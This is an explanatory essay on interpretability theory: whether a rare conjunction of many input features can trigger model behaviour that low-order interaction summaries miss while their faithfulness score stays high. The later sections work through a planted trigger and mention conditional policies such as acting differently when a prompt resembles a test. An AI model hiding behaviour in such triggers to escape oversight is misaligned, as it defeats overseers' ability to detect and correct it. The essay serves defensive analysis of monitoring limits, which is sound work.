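# Can a model's behaviour hide in high-order feature interactions that sparse summaries miss?

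## What is a feature interaction, and what does a sparse summary leave out?

A neural network combines many pieces of input, called features, into one output, and the effect of one feature often depends on which others are present. A feature interaction is an effect of a set of features on the output that is not the sum of the effects of its smaller parts. Since even 100 features form about 10³⁰ sets, nobody can list every interaction. Explanations of a network therefore often use a sparse summary, which approximates the network with a small number of feature effects and interactions, usually among a few features at a time. Such a summary can predict the network's output well on average and still omit a behaviour that appears only when many features occur together.

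In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) illustrate the need for interactions with a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier, which scores text as positive or negative, rates the line as positive. Removing "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", and the rating turns negative. Many explanation methods score each word separately, and on this line they attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". A reader of those scores would conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. The positive sentiment actually comes from the two words together, as a double negative, which a list of single-word scores cannot express.

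### Features, masks and interactions

A feature can be any unit whose presence or absence an analyst varies. In the review line, the features are the six words. Kang and colleagues also use whole sentences and patches of an image. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use directions inside the model. They get these from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites the model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions.

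A mask specifies which input features to keep and which to remove before querying the model. For text, the analyst replaces each removed word with a neutral placeholder. A six-word line has 2⁶ = 64 masks, from the full line down to six placeholders. The value function assigns each mask a number based on the model's output on the masked input. For the classifier, this number is the raw score of the class "positive". A language model that writes a whole answer has no single score, so Kang and colleagues measure how much probability the model still gives to its original answer when parts of the prompt are removed.

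A value function describes only one input, so a review with different words has a different value function. Because masking only removes features, the analysis of one prompt covers that prompt and versions of it with features removed. It does not cover combinations that include a feature the prompt lacks.

As an invented example, suppose the classifier outputs +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and only the words "never" and "fails" are added or removed while the other four words of the review line stay in place. The score is +1 with neither word, −1 with either word alone, and +1 with both. Adding either word alone changes the score by −2, so the sum of the separate effects predicts 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 for the full line. The actual score is +1, which is 4 higher. This difference of +4 is an interaction of order 2, where the order is the number of features in the interacting set.

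The same numbers help explain the misleading single-word scores. The Shapley value, a standard method for scoring features one at a time, divides each joint effect equally among the features involved, as Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. Each of the two words would get its own −2 plus half of the joint +4, for a score of zero. A slightly larger joint effect would make both scores positive, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues report.

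Interactions can also be negative. When Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model what a photograph showed, it answered that a dog was playing with a basketball. Together, the image patches showing the dog and the ball supported this answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. Patches showing different parts of the dog supported it by less than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they carried overlapping information.

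### The same function in two bases

An analyst can write any value function as a weighted sum of building blocks, and two sets of blocks, or bases, are in common use. In the AND basis, each block is a product of variables zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. For example, z₁z₂ is 1 only when both features are present. In the parity basis, each block is a product of variables xᵢ, where xᵢ is +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is absent. The product x₁x₂ is therefore +1 when both features are present or both are absent, and −1 when only one is present.

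Two simple behaviours are AND, which outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one is present. We can convert each from one basis to the other using zᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2.

| Behaviour | In the AND basis | In the parity basis |
|---|---|---|
| AND | z₁z₂ | (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4 |
| XOR | z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂ | (1 − x₁x₂)/2 |

Whether a behaviour counts as sparse depends on the basis. Apart from constants, XOR has one term in the parity basis and three in the AND basis, while AND has three terms in the parity basis and one in the AND basis. With the invented numbers above, the review line's score is the pure parity x₁x₂, which becomes 1 − 2z₁ − 2z₂ + 4z₁z₂ in the AND basis. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. An AND of ten features has one term in the AND basis and 1,023 non-constant terms in the parity basis,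 and the counts are reversed for a parity of ten features.

The highest order in the sum is the same in both bases. Replacing every x in a product of r variables with 2z − 1 gives products of at most r variables, and the reverse substitution also never raises the order. So the claim that a network uses no interaction above order five means the same thing in both bases. The number of interactions can change with the basis, so a claim that a network uses only fifty must specify the basis.

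### Fourier and Harsanyi coefficients

The weight of one parity function in the sum is a Fourier coefficient. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every function f of n plus-or-minus-one variables has exactly one expansion of the form

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x_S,

where the sum runs over all sets S of features and x_S is the product of the variables in S (for the empty set it is 1). To find the coefficient f̂(S), one averages f(x) · x_S over all 2ⁿ masks. Take XOR and the set of both features. On the two masks where XOR outputs 1, the product x₁x₂ is −1, and the other two masks add nothing. The average is −2/4 = −1/2, the coefficient in the table.

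Parity functions are orthonormal, meaning that over all masks the product of two different ones averages to 0 and the square of each averages to 1. It follows that the squared Fourier coefficients add up to the average of f² (Parseval's identity). The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the squares of all the others add up to the variance. We can therefore divide the variance of a model's output among sets of features and measure how much belongs to large sets.

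The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a non-zero Fourier coefficient. The weight above degree d is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets with more than d features, and a function is low-degree if nearly all its weight lies on small sets. AND and XOR both have degree 2, but they differ in how much of their variance lies above degree 1. Each of the four coefficients of AND is 1/4, so its variance is 3/16, of which 1/16, or a third, lies above degree 1. For XOR, the variance is 1/4 and all of it lies above degree 1.

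In the AND basis, the weight of a conjunction is its Harsanyi coefficient, a notion from game theory that also goes by the names Möbius coefficient and Harsanyi dividend. Ren and colleagues calculate it from the value function v. For a non-empty set S,

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(T) is the output when the model receives only the features in T. For a pair this amounts to "both, minus the first alone, minus the second alone, plus neither", which for the review line gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The coefficients have a convenient property. On any mask, the output equals the output with everything removed plus the coefficients of all the sets that survive the mask intact. Removing one member of a set switches the whole term off, and this is why Ren and colleagues interpret each term as an AND relationship. The match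 is exact on all 2ⁿ masks as long as one keeps all the coefficients.

AND terms are easier to read as conditions, but they are harder to measure. A Harsanyi coefficient of order 10 is a signed sum of 1,024 model outputs. If each output has an independent random error, the coefficient's typical error is √1,024 = 32 times as large as that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages over masks, so such errors tend to cancel. Kang and colleagues chose the parity basis for this reason and derived the AND terms from it.

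The same functions can also be described by their sensitivity. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) defines the sensitivity at an input, here a mask, as the number of single features whose flip, from present to absent or back, changes the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all masks, and maximum sensitivity is its largest value. The influence of a feature is the fraction of masks on which flipping that feature changes the output. The influences of all features add up to the total influence, which equals the average sensitivity. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, it also equals the average size of the sets in the Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. A low average sensitivity is therefore a sign that most of the weight is on small sets.

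For a parity of n features, flipping any feature changes the output on every mask, so the average and maximum sensitivity are both n. O'Donnell shows that each feature of an n-feature AND has influence 2¹⁻ⁿ, so the average sensitivity is n · 2¹⁻ⁿ, or about 0.02 for ten features. But on the one mask where all ten are present, removing any of them changes the output, so the maximum sensitivity is 10.

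### What faithfulness measures

The usual grade for a summary is its faithfulness, R², the share of the variance of the model's output, over randomly masked inputs, that the summary predicts. If f is the value function and g the summary, then

R² = 1 − (average of (g − f)²) / (variance of f).

A perfect summary has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. Kang and colleagues estimate R² on 10,000 random masks for each input and average the results over inputs.

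Ma and colleagues prove an exact link between faithfulness and degree. If each feature stays in the mask independently with the same probability, the best summary of order r misses exactly the share of variance that belongs to interactions above order r. When the probability is one half, all masks are equally likely and this share is the Fourier weight above degree r divided by the variance. Other probabilities make some masks more likely than others, so the same model gets a different R².

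For AND, the best summary without interactions is (1 + x₁ + x₂)/4. It predicts 3/4 when both features are present, 1/4 when one is, and −1/4 when neither is, while the true outputs are 1, 0 and 0. Its R² is 2/3, even though it misses the defining fact about AND, that both features are necessary. For XOR, the best such summary is the constant 1/2, and R² drops to zero. A first-order summary can therefore look like a fair approximation of a conjunction of two features, although it fails visibly on a parity such as XOR.

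Even good summaries leave some of a model's behaviour unexplained. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses a simpler model of observable text features to approximate a language model that grades writing. The simpler model reaches an R² between 0.81 and 0.95, so it fails to reproduce about 5% to 19% of the variance in the grades. The study presents its explanation as covering a substantial portion of the grading and doesn't call it complete.

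R² also doesn't measure where the errors fall. Suppose a yes-or-no output is 1 on half of the masks and 0 on the other half, and a summary has an R² of 0.95. The mean squared error is then 0.0125. The summary could be off by about 0.11 on every mask, which would rarely matter, or it could be exactly right on 98.75% of the masks and completely wrong on the remaining 1.25%.

### What overseers want from a summary

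People who oversee AI systems would like a summary that shows when a model will act in a certain way. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that a good explanation of a behaviour should help people predict what the model will do when some detail of the input changes. For instance, if misleading parameter names cause a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should make the error go away.

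*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interaction that meets this standard. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, the moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. This version has a clear answer, but the model got it wrong about 92% of the time. Single-word scores pointed to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. An analysis of interactions found one of order 4, involving the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

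A list of relevant features is much less useful when it leaves out how they relate to each other. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools that read a model's internal activations and asked them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools' output almost always described both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

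Overseers also want to trust that an explanation leaves out nothing important. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, warns that many behaviours remain unexplained and that dangerous or deceptive ones may be among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a completeness test that can look for gaps. The analyst replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values from a baseline distribution and checks whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the explanation is approximately complete, but only for the distribution tested. The same work cautions that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, and recommends stress tests on prompts that could expose other mechanisms.

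The goals of keeping a list short and making it complete can conflict. For example, an assistant might reply in French when k specified features are all present in the prompt, and in English otherwise. The features may be ordinary, such as a greeting, a date or the word "river". French is a harmless, easily recognised stand-in for any behaviour that an overseer would want to know about. The condition is a rare conjunction, meaning that it requires many features to be present together and so holds on few inputs. If such a condition switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent, it is a trigger, and somebody may have planted it on purpose. A model might also have a conditional policy, which is a consistent way of acting that it follows only in some kind of situation, such as when the prompt resembles a test.

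The output is 1 for a French reply and 0 for an English one. In the AND basis, the whole behaviour is the single term z₁z₂…z_k, and an overseer who saw this term would know the exact condition. A summary that stops at order five cannot contain the term if k is greater than five. With k = 10 and each feature removed with probability one half, the model replies in French on one mask in 1,024, so the French replies add very little to the variance that R² measures.

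Some researchers argue that such terms hardly occur. Ren and colleagues' proof that networks encode only a small number of interactions assumes that all interactions above some order M have zero effect. They defend this assumption with the example of an AND of 100 features, which would stop working if any one feature were missing. They argue that such a pattern usually counts as overfitting and that networks do not commonly learn it, although they allow for a few special cases. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) relies on the same condition under the name "bounded interaction order". The assumption may well be reasonable for a network's ordinary behaviour. But the French-replying assistant with k above M violates it by construction, so a proof that assumes it cannot rule out that a given model contains such a rule.

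## When does mathematics guarantee that low-order interactions are enough?

Ren and colleagues assume that no interaction above a certain order has any effect. In other theorems, a limit on high-order interactions follows from a different property of the function, such as how often flipping one feature changes its output or what kind of circuit computes it. Nearly all of these theorems average over uniformly random inputs, in which each feature is independently present with probability one half. The random masks used for the faithfulness score have the same distribution.

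### Low average sensitivity

The most general guarantee needs only a low average sensitivity, or total influence, I(f). For a function with outputs +1 and −1, this is the sum of |S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S. Let W be the weight on sets of d or more features. Then

I(f) ≥ Σ |S| · f̂(S)², summed only over sets with |S| ≥ d, since the omitted terms are never negative,

and this sum is at least d · W, since every remaining |S| is at least d.

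Dividing by d gives W ≤ I(f)/d. W is also the mean squared error of a summary that keeps only the smaller sets. For example, if two single-feature flips change the output on average, sets of 20 or more features carry at most a tenth of the weight. The inequality also holds for real-valued outputs if a feature's influence is defined by halving the change its flip causes, squaring the result, and averaging.

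An analyst can estimate total influence by sampling. Each trial draws a random mask, flips one randomly chosen feature, and records whether the output changes. The estimate is the share of trials in which the output changes, multiplied by the number of features. If there are 100 features and the total influence is 2, the standard error after 10,000 trials is about 0.14.

The bound is often loose. A majority vote over 101 features has a total influence of about 8, so the inequality allows up to a tenth of the weight to lie on sets of 80 or more features, but the true share is smaller. The bound also limits the absolute error, whereas R² divides the error by the variance, so it constrains R² less when the output is almost always the same.

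### Circuits of AND and OR gates

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) proved a much stronger bound for functions that a small, shallow circuit can compute. The circuit has G gates in a fixed number of layers, h. Each gate outputs the AND or the OR of any number of inputs, and features may be negated. For any error ε, sets of size up to order (log(G/ε))ʰ carry all but ε of the weight. Tal (2017) lowered this size to order (log G)ʰ⁻¹ · log(1/ε). Once d is large enough, Tal's bound on the weight of sets larger than d therefore shrinks exponentially with d, while the total-influence bound shrinks only like 1/d.

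The proof works by fixing most of the features at random and examining what remains. In a part of the circuit that is an OR of ANDs, an AND with many inputs very probably has at least one input fixed at 0, so it drops out. Håstad's switching lemma (1986) makes this precise with decision trees. A decision tree reads one feature at a time, and the values read so far determine which feature comes next. Its depth is the largest number of features it reads. If each AND has at most w inputs and each feature stays free with probability 1/(10w), then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵗ a decision tree of depth less than t computes the remaining function.

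A shallow decision tree is equivalent to an AND of small ORs. These ANDs merge with the layer of ANDs above them, so the circuit loses a layer. Repeating the step reduces the whole circuit to a shallow tree. A tree of depth t has degree at most t, so it has no interactions among more than t features. If each feature stays free with probability p, a set of k features keeps about pk of them. A function with much weight on very large sets would therefore usually still have fairly large interactions after the fixing. The shallow tree has no such interactions, so the original function must have had little weight on very large sets.

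The theorem assumes uniform inputs and allows a small average squared error. It also depends heavily on the type of gate. Parity has all its weight on the set of all n features, so a constant-depth circuit of AND and OR gates needs a number of gates exponential in a power of n to compute it. Threshold gates can compute parity with two layers and n + 1 gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some fixed value, and 0 otherwise. Let N be the number of features present, and let Tⱼ be a gate that outputs 1 when N is at least j. The sum T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … ± Tₙ equals 1 when N is odd and 0 when N is even, so one more threshold gate completes the computation.

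Little of a single threshold gate's behaviour can come from high-order feature interactions. Yuval Peres (2004) showed that the gate's Fourier weight on sets of d or more features is at most of order 1/√d, whatever its input weights and however many features there are. High-order interactions can become large when a second layer combines several gates.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also compute weighted sums and averages over many positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate transformers of limited numerical precision. This limits what such transformers can compute, but it doesn't rule out parity, because threshold circuits can compute parity. The theorem for AND and OR circuits therefore doesn't automatically apply to transformers. Whether trained transformers learn high-order functions is a separate question.

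### How many features matter

A low-order summary can still be very long, since 100 features form about 79 million sets of at most five. Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) limits the number of features needed to approximate a function f with outputs +1 and −1. Some junta, meaning a function that depends on only a few features, agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs. It needs at most 2^(O(I(f)/ε)) features, where O(·) hides a constant factor, and this bound does not depend on n.

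The proof has three steps:

1. By the total-influence inequality, sets of more than k = 2I(f)/ε features carry at most ε/2 of the weight, so one can drop them.
2. Keep only the features whose influence is at least some small τ. Influences add up to I(f), so at most I(f)/τ features remain.
3. Drop every smaller set that contains a discarded feature. A standard inequality, hypercontractivity, shows that a feature of influence α contributes at most 3ᵏ · α^(3/2) to the weight on sets of up to k features. Because of the exponent 3/2, features of small influence contribute little even when there are many of them. A small enough τ keeps their total contribution below ε/2.

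Taking the sign of the remaining sum gives the junta. The junta differs from f only on inputs where the squared error is at least 1, and these make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

For a total influence of 2 and an error of 0.1, this argument allows more than 10⁴¹ features, so the bound sets no useful limit for any real prompt. The guarantee also weakens as total influence rises. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theorem becomes useless once total influence grows faster than log n, because the junta may then include every feature.

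The junta theorem also assumes that the probability of each feature being present stays away from 0 and 1, as *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) explains. Suppose that each of n features is present with probability 1/n and the output is 1 if at least one is present. For large n, the output is 1 about 63% of the time. The total influence, scaled for such inputs, stays bounded as n grows, yet no function of a fixed number of features approximates the output well.

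The same work proves a replacement theorem for increasing functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when a feature is added. If such a function meets a sensitivity condition called bounded relative boundary, an OR of small ANDs approximates it, although the ANDs may together involve many features. This setting is closer to natural language, where a given word is absent from most texts. Random masks that keep each feature with probability one half satisfy the junta theorem's condition, while the natural frequencies of words often do not.

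### How many coefficients matter

Even a junta on 20 features can have about a million Fourier coefficients. Fourier entropy measures how widely the weight spreads over them. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so they define a probability for each set. The entropy is

H(f) = Σ f̂(S)² · log₂(1/f̂(S)²).

A low entropy H guarantees a short summary, as Paraashar and Saurabh explain, because 2^(H/ε) coefficients are enough to carry all but ε of the weight. The sets whose squared coefficient is below 2^(−H/ε) have a total weight of at most ε, because otherwise they alone would contribute more than H to the entropy. There are at most 2^(H/ε) remaining sets, since the squared coefficients add up to 1.

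The Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture (Friedgut and Kalai, 1996) is that H(f) ≤ C · I(f) for a single constant C and all functions with outputs +1 and −1. If it is true, low total influence guarantees a summary whose length does not depend on n. Mansour's related conjecture (1995) is that, for an OR of t ANDs (a DNF with t terms), t^(O(log(1/ε))) coefficients carry all but ε of the weight. Such a function has total influence of at most order log t, so the Entropy-Influence conjecture would imply that the number of coefficients needed is polynomial in t for any fixed error.

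Both conjectures are still open in general in late 2026. The AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 settled many old problems, but neither conjecture is among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Several partial results come close. In *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026) note that a version with an extra factor of log n has long been known. They also list classes of functions for which the full conjecture holds, including AND, OR, majority and every function that depends only on the number of features present.

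González and colleagues prove the conjecture for new classes of functions by induction. They split a function on one feature and compare its entropy with the average entropy of the two halves. If the difference is at most a constant times that feature's influence, and every later split can also be made on a feature that meets this bound, the conjecture holds for the whole function. The choice of feature can matter. In one of their examples, a stronger inequality, which implies this bound, holds with a constant of 38 for a suitable feature but fails for a poorly chosen one.

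Paraashar and Saurabh bound the entropy by how hard the function is to compute. If a randomised procedure computes f by querying q parities of its choice, with an error probability of at most one third on every input, the entropy is at most of order q. This bound doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it requires a procedure that works on every input.

The main advance of 2026 is *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions* (Shmalo, 2026), which proves the conjecture for all linear threshold functions, the functions a single threshold gate can compute. The constant is below 8.937, and the weights are unrestricted. The proof orders the features by the size of their weights. When the features with larger weights than a given feature vary and the rest stay fixed, the masks on which flipping the given feature changes the output cannot form increasing chains, so there are few of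 them. Shmalo uses this to show that a set drawn according to the squared coefficients tends to contain many heavy features whenever it contains a light one. Such sets are easier to predict and so have lower entropy.

Shmalo also treats arbitrary yes-or-no combinations of m threshold functions, for which the constant grows only with log m. For 1,024 threshold functions, which could be the hidden units of a two-layer threshold network, the constant is about 45. The network can still be high-order, because parity is such a combination and its total influence is n.

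The constants also limit the result's practical value. A single threshold function with a total influence of 2 has an entropy of at most about 18 bits. By the argument above, covering all but a tenth of the weight could then take as many as 2¹⁷⁹ coefficients, so the guarantee is informative only with more than 179 features.

The restriction to yes-or-no outputs also matters for language models, since analysts often use a real-valued score. González and colleagues give a counterexample for real-valued functions, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n. Its total influence is 1, but its entropy is log₂ n, which grows without limit as n increases. The function has no interactions, but a faithful summary must still list almost all n features.

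### Influential features and the query procedure

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture does cover real-valued outputs, as long as they stay within fixed limits. A probability qualifies, since it lies between 0 and 1, whereas a raw score may have no such limits. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that every function f of degree at most d with outputs between −1 and 1 has a feature of influence at least

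c · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶,

where Var(f) is the variance under uniform inputs and c is about 0.00008. Turturean, who posted the proof in November 2026, obtained it with a non-public Anthropic model inside a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it. Earlier bounds for general functions of this kind shrank exponentially with d. For yes-or-no outputs, a polynomial bound was already available.

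The proof relies on certificates, which *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains in a shorter version of the argument. An ordinary certificate for an input is a set of features whose values settle the output regardless of the rest. For an AND, one absent feature is enough to certify the output 0, but certifying the output 1 takes all the features. A fractional certificate instead assigns a weight to each feature. For any other input, the features that differ between the two inputs must have a total weight at least as large as the difference in output. The size of the certificate is the sum of its weights.

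A bounded polynomial of low degree cannot change too quickly, and for this reason every input has a fractional certificate whose cost is at most of order d². This earlier result by Agarwal and Ben-David is the only step that uses the degree. Turturean's new inequality then shows that cheap certificates force some feature to be influential. In one version, for a function with outputs 0 and 1, the largest influence is at least

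μ(1 − μ) / (m₀ · m₁),

where μ is the share of inputs with output 1, and m₀ and m₁ are the median certificate costs among inputs with outputs 0 and 1.

The proof replaces a real-valued function with one that indicates whether the output exceeds a level t near the mean. Inputs whose output is close to t have very large certificates. Blanc and colleagues note that a version of the inequality based on the largest certificate would therefore fail. A few such inputs don't affect the median certificate size, so the bound based on the median carries over to the original function.

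The theorem justifies a simple way of predicting f on a given input while reading few of its features:

1. Calculate the variance of f over all inputs that agree with the features read so far. If it is small, output the mean of f over those inputs and stop.
2. Otherwise, read the feature with the largest influence on the remaining function.
3. Fix that feature at the value found and return to step 1.

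Suppose the output equals x₂ when feature 1 is present and x₃ when it is absent. Each of the three features has influence 1/2, so the total influence is 3/2. Once the procedure reads feature 1, the output depends on only one other feature, and the total influence falls to 1. Reading that feature determines the output. The procedure reads only two features on any input, but a fixed list would have to include all three because the second feature it reads depends on the value of the first.

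In general, each reading lowers the expected total influence of what remains by exactly the influence of the feature just read. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) also uses this fact in its proof. A bounded function of degree d starts with a total influence of at most d. While the variance of what remains is not small, Turturean's theorem guarantees a feature that removes at least a minimum amount of influence, so the process must usually end soon. For outputs between 0 and 1, the prediction is within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs after at most (2d)⁸ · ε⁻¹⁴ · δ⁻⁸ readings. This bound does not depend on the number of features, but with d = 2 and both errors at 0.1 it exceeds 10²⁶, so it shows how the number of readings grows but is too large to be a practical limit. The procedure also assumes that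 f is already known, so the bound applies to how much of an input one must read, not to how many queries it takes to discover f.

The conjecture came from quantum computing, where the probability that a quantum algorithm accepts after T queries is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. The procedure therefore lets an ordinary algorithm simulate the quantum one on most inputs. Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this does not affect Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Shor's algorithm works on periodic inputs, which are a tiny fraction of all inputs, and the simulation may fail on all of them.

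Huffstutler and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that depends on this fraction. If a yes-or-no question is defined on only a fraction δ of all inputs and a quantum algorithm can answer it with Q queries, an ordinary algorithm can answer it correctly on all but a fraction ε of those inputs with order Q⁶/(εδ)² queries. When the question is defined on one input in a million, the factor 1/δ² alone is 10¹².

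Some of these guarantees extend beyond uniform inputs. Turturean notes that, by a result of Girish and colleagues, bounds of the same kind hold if each feature is present independently with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. The features must still be independent, which words in ordinary text are not. The theorem also requires f to be bounded and to have degree at most d. Dropping the high-order terms of a bounded function can push its values outside the bounds. For example, the first-order summary of AND can predict −1/4.

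### Maximum sensitivity and exact degree

The sensitivity theorem, which Hao Huang proved in 2019, bounds the degree of functions with two possible outputs. If no input has more than s features that would each change the output when flipped alone, the degree is at most s², so a summary of order s² can reproduce the function exactly on every input. The theorem makes no assumption about how likely the inputs are.

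The proof treats the 2ⁿ inputs as corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one feature. Huang showed that any set of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. He gave each edge a plus or minus sign so that the resulting matrix A satisfies A² = n times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then √n and half are −√n. Any submatrix that keeps more than half of the rows and the matching columns must have an eigenvalue of at least √n. Since its entries are 0, 1 and −1, some row must have at least √n nonzero entries, which correspond to neighbours in the set.

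Gotsman and Linial had already linked this fact to sensitivity in 1992. If f has outputs +1 and −1 and degree n, its product with the parity of all n features has a non-zero average, so the product takes one of its two values on more than half of the corners. By the fact above, some corner in this set has at least √n neighbours that are also in the set. Parity changes sign along every edge, so f must change between any two neighbours in the set, and its sensitivity at that corner is at least √n. If f has a smaller degree d, the same argument applies to a set of d features with a non-zero coefficient once the other features are fixed.

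The square in Huang's bound is necessary. Suppose nine features are split into three groups of three, and the output is 1 if every group has at least one feature present and 0 otherwise. On any input, at most three of the nine single-feature flips change the output, yet the degree is 9.

Maximum sensitivity is much harder to measure than average sensitivity. Sampling masks gives only a lower bound, because an untested mask may have a higher value. Flipping one feature at a time can also miss changes that require flipping several at once. Block sensitivity accounts for these by counting how many separate groups of features can each change the output when flipped together. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that block sensitivity can grow faster than the square of ordinary sensitivity.

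### Average-case and every-input guarantees

The theorems divide according to whether they permit exceptions.

| Result | What it requires | What it guarantees | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-influence inequality | Low average sensitivity | Little weight on large sets | On average over uniform inputs |
| Linial, Mansour and Nisan; Tal | A small constant-depth circuit of AND and OR gates | Very little weight on large sets | On average over uniform inputs |
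| Friedgut's junta theorem | Two possible outputs and low total influence | Agreement with a function of few features | On most uniform inputs |
| Entropy-influence bound of Shmalo | A linear threshold function with low total influence | Most weight on a limited number of coefficients | On average over uniform inputs |
| Query procedure from Turturean | Bounded outputs and low degree | A close prediction from few features | On most uniform inputs |
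| Huang's sensitivity theorem | Two possible outputs and low maximum sensitivity | Low exact degree | On every input |

A decision tree of depth t has degree at most t, so it also gives a guarantee that holds for every input. In both cases, the premise is a claim about every input too.

It is hard to turn an average-case guarantee into one that covers every input by shrinking the average error. If the mean squared error is η, the error can reach a size a on at most a fraction η/a² of inputs. With n features, a single input is a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the total, so this argument rules out an error of size a on every input only if η is below a²/2ⁿ. For 20 features and an error of one half, η would have to be below about 0.00000024. Tal's bound for AND and OR circuits requires interactions up to order at least n to reach an average error of 2⁻ⁿ, so the summary would have to include every interaction.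 A conjunction of many features has a tiny average sensitivity, so it falls well within the average-case theorems, but Huang's theorem still allows it a high degree.

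## How can a rare conjunction escape a summary that is accurate on average?

The assistant that replies in French only when k particular features are all present follows a rare conjunction. The Fourier expansion of this rule can be worked out in full, so we can calculate how much of the rule a low-order summary keeps and how little R² falls when the rest is left out. Most of the figures below follow from this expansion by arithmetic, and only the theorems need a source.

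### The Fourier expansion of an AND

Let the output be 1 for French and 0 for English, and let each feature be present with probability one half, independently of the others. Since zᵢ = (1 + xᵢ)/2, the rule is

z₁z₂…z_k = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · … · (1 + x_k)/2.

Each term in the expanded product comes from choosing either the 1 or the xᵢ from each factor. Each set of features corresponds to exactly one way of making these choices, so the expansion contains all 2ᵏ parities, each with coefficient 2⁻ᵏ. O'Donnell builds the Fourier expansion of any function from products of this type, because each one equals 1 on a single input and 0 on all others.

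The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients of the 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets, or 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). For ten features this is about 0.001, and each of the 1,023 sets contributes equally. Ten of these sets are single features and 45 are pairs, so a summary limited to single features and pairs captures 55/1,023, or 5.4%, of the variance.

On the one mask that triggers French, every xᵢ is +1, so every product is too. The summary therefore predicts the number of terms it keeps, including the constant, divided by 1,024. That is 56/1,024, or about 0.055, while the true output is 1. With one of the ten features missing, the summary predicts about 0.035, so it barely distinguishes that case from the trigger.

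Adding higher-order interactions improves the prediction slowly. On the triggering mask, a summary of order r predicts a fraction of the effect equal to the chance of getting at most r heads in k tosses of a fair coin, where k is the number of features in the trigger. To predict more than half of the effect, a summary needs interactions up to order 5 when k is 10 and up to order 10 when k is 20. A summary of order 5 predicts only 2% of the effect of a 20-feature trigger.

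### A high score despite a large omission

A real assistant also has ordinary behaviour, which a summary may describe well. Suppose we measure the log-odds of a French reply, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of French to the probability of English. Other features affect the log-odds individually and in pairs, giving it an average of −4 and a variance of 1. At −4, the assistant replies in French about 2% of the time. When all k trigger features are present, they add 5, which raises that probability to about 73%.

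Because the trigger uses separate, independent features, its variance adds to that of the ordinary part, giving a total of 1 + 25 · 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). The best pairwise summary reproduces the ordinary part exactly and misses only the trigger's terms above order 2. For k = 10, these terms have a variance of 0.023 out of a total of 1.024, so R² is 0.977.

| Features in the trigger | Share of masks that contain it | R² of the best pairwise summary | Part of the effect predicted on a triggered input |
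|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.778 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.977 | 5.5% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.9992 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.99998 | 0.02% |

From one row to the next, R² improves while the prediction for triggered inputs gets worse. With ten trigger features, the summary gives a typical triggered input a 2.4% probability of French instead of 73%. Even if the 20 features added 100 to the log-odds instead of 5, R² would still be 0.99.

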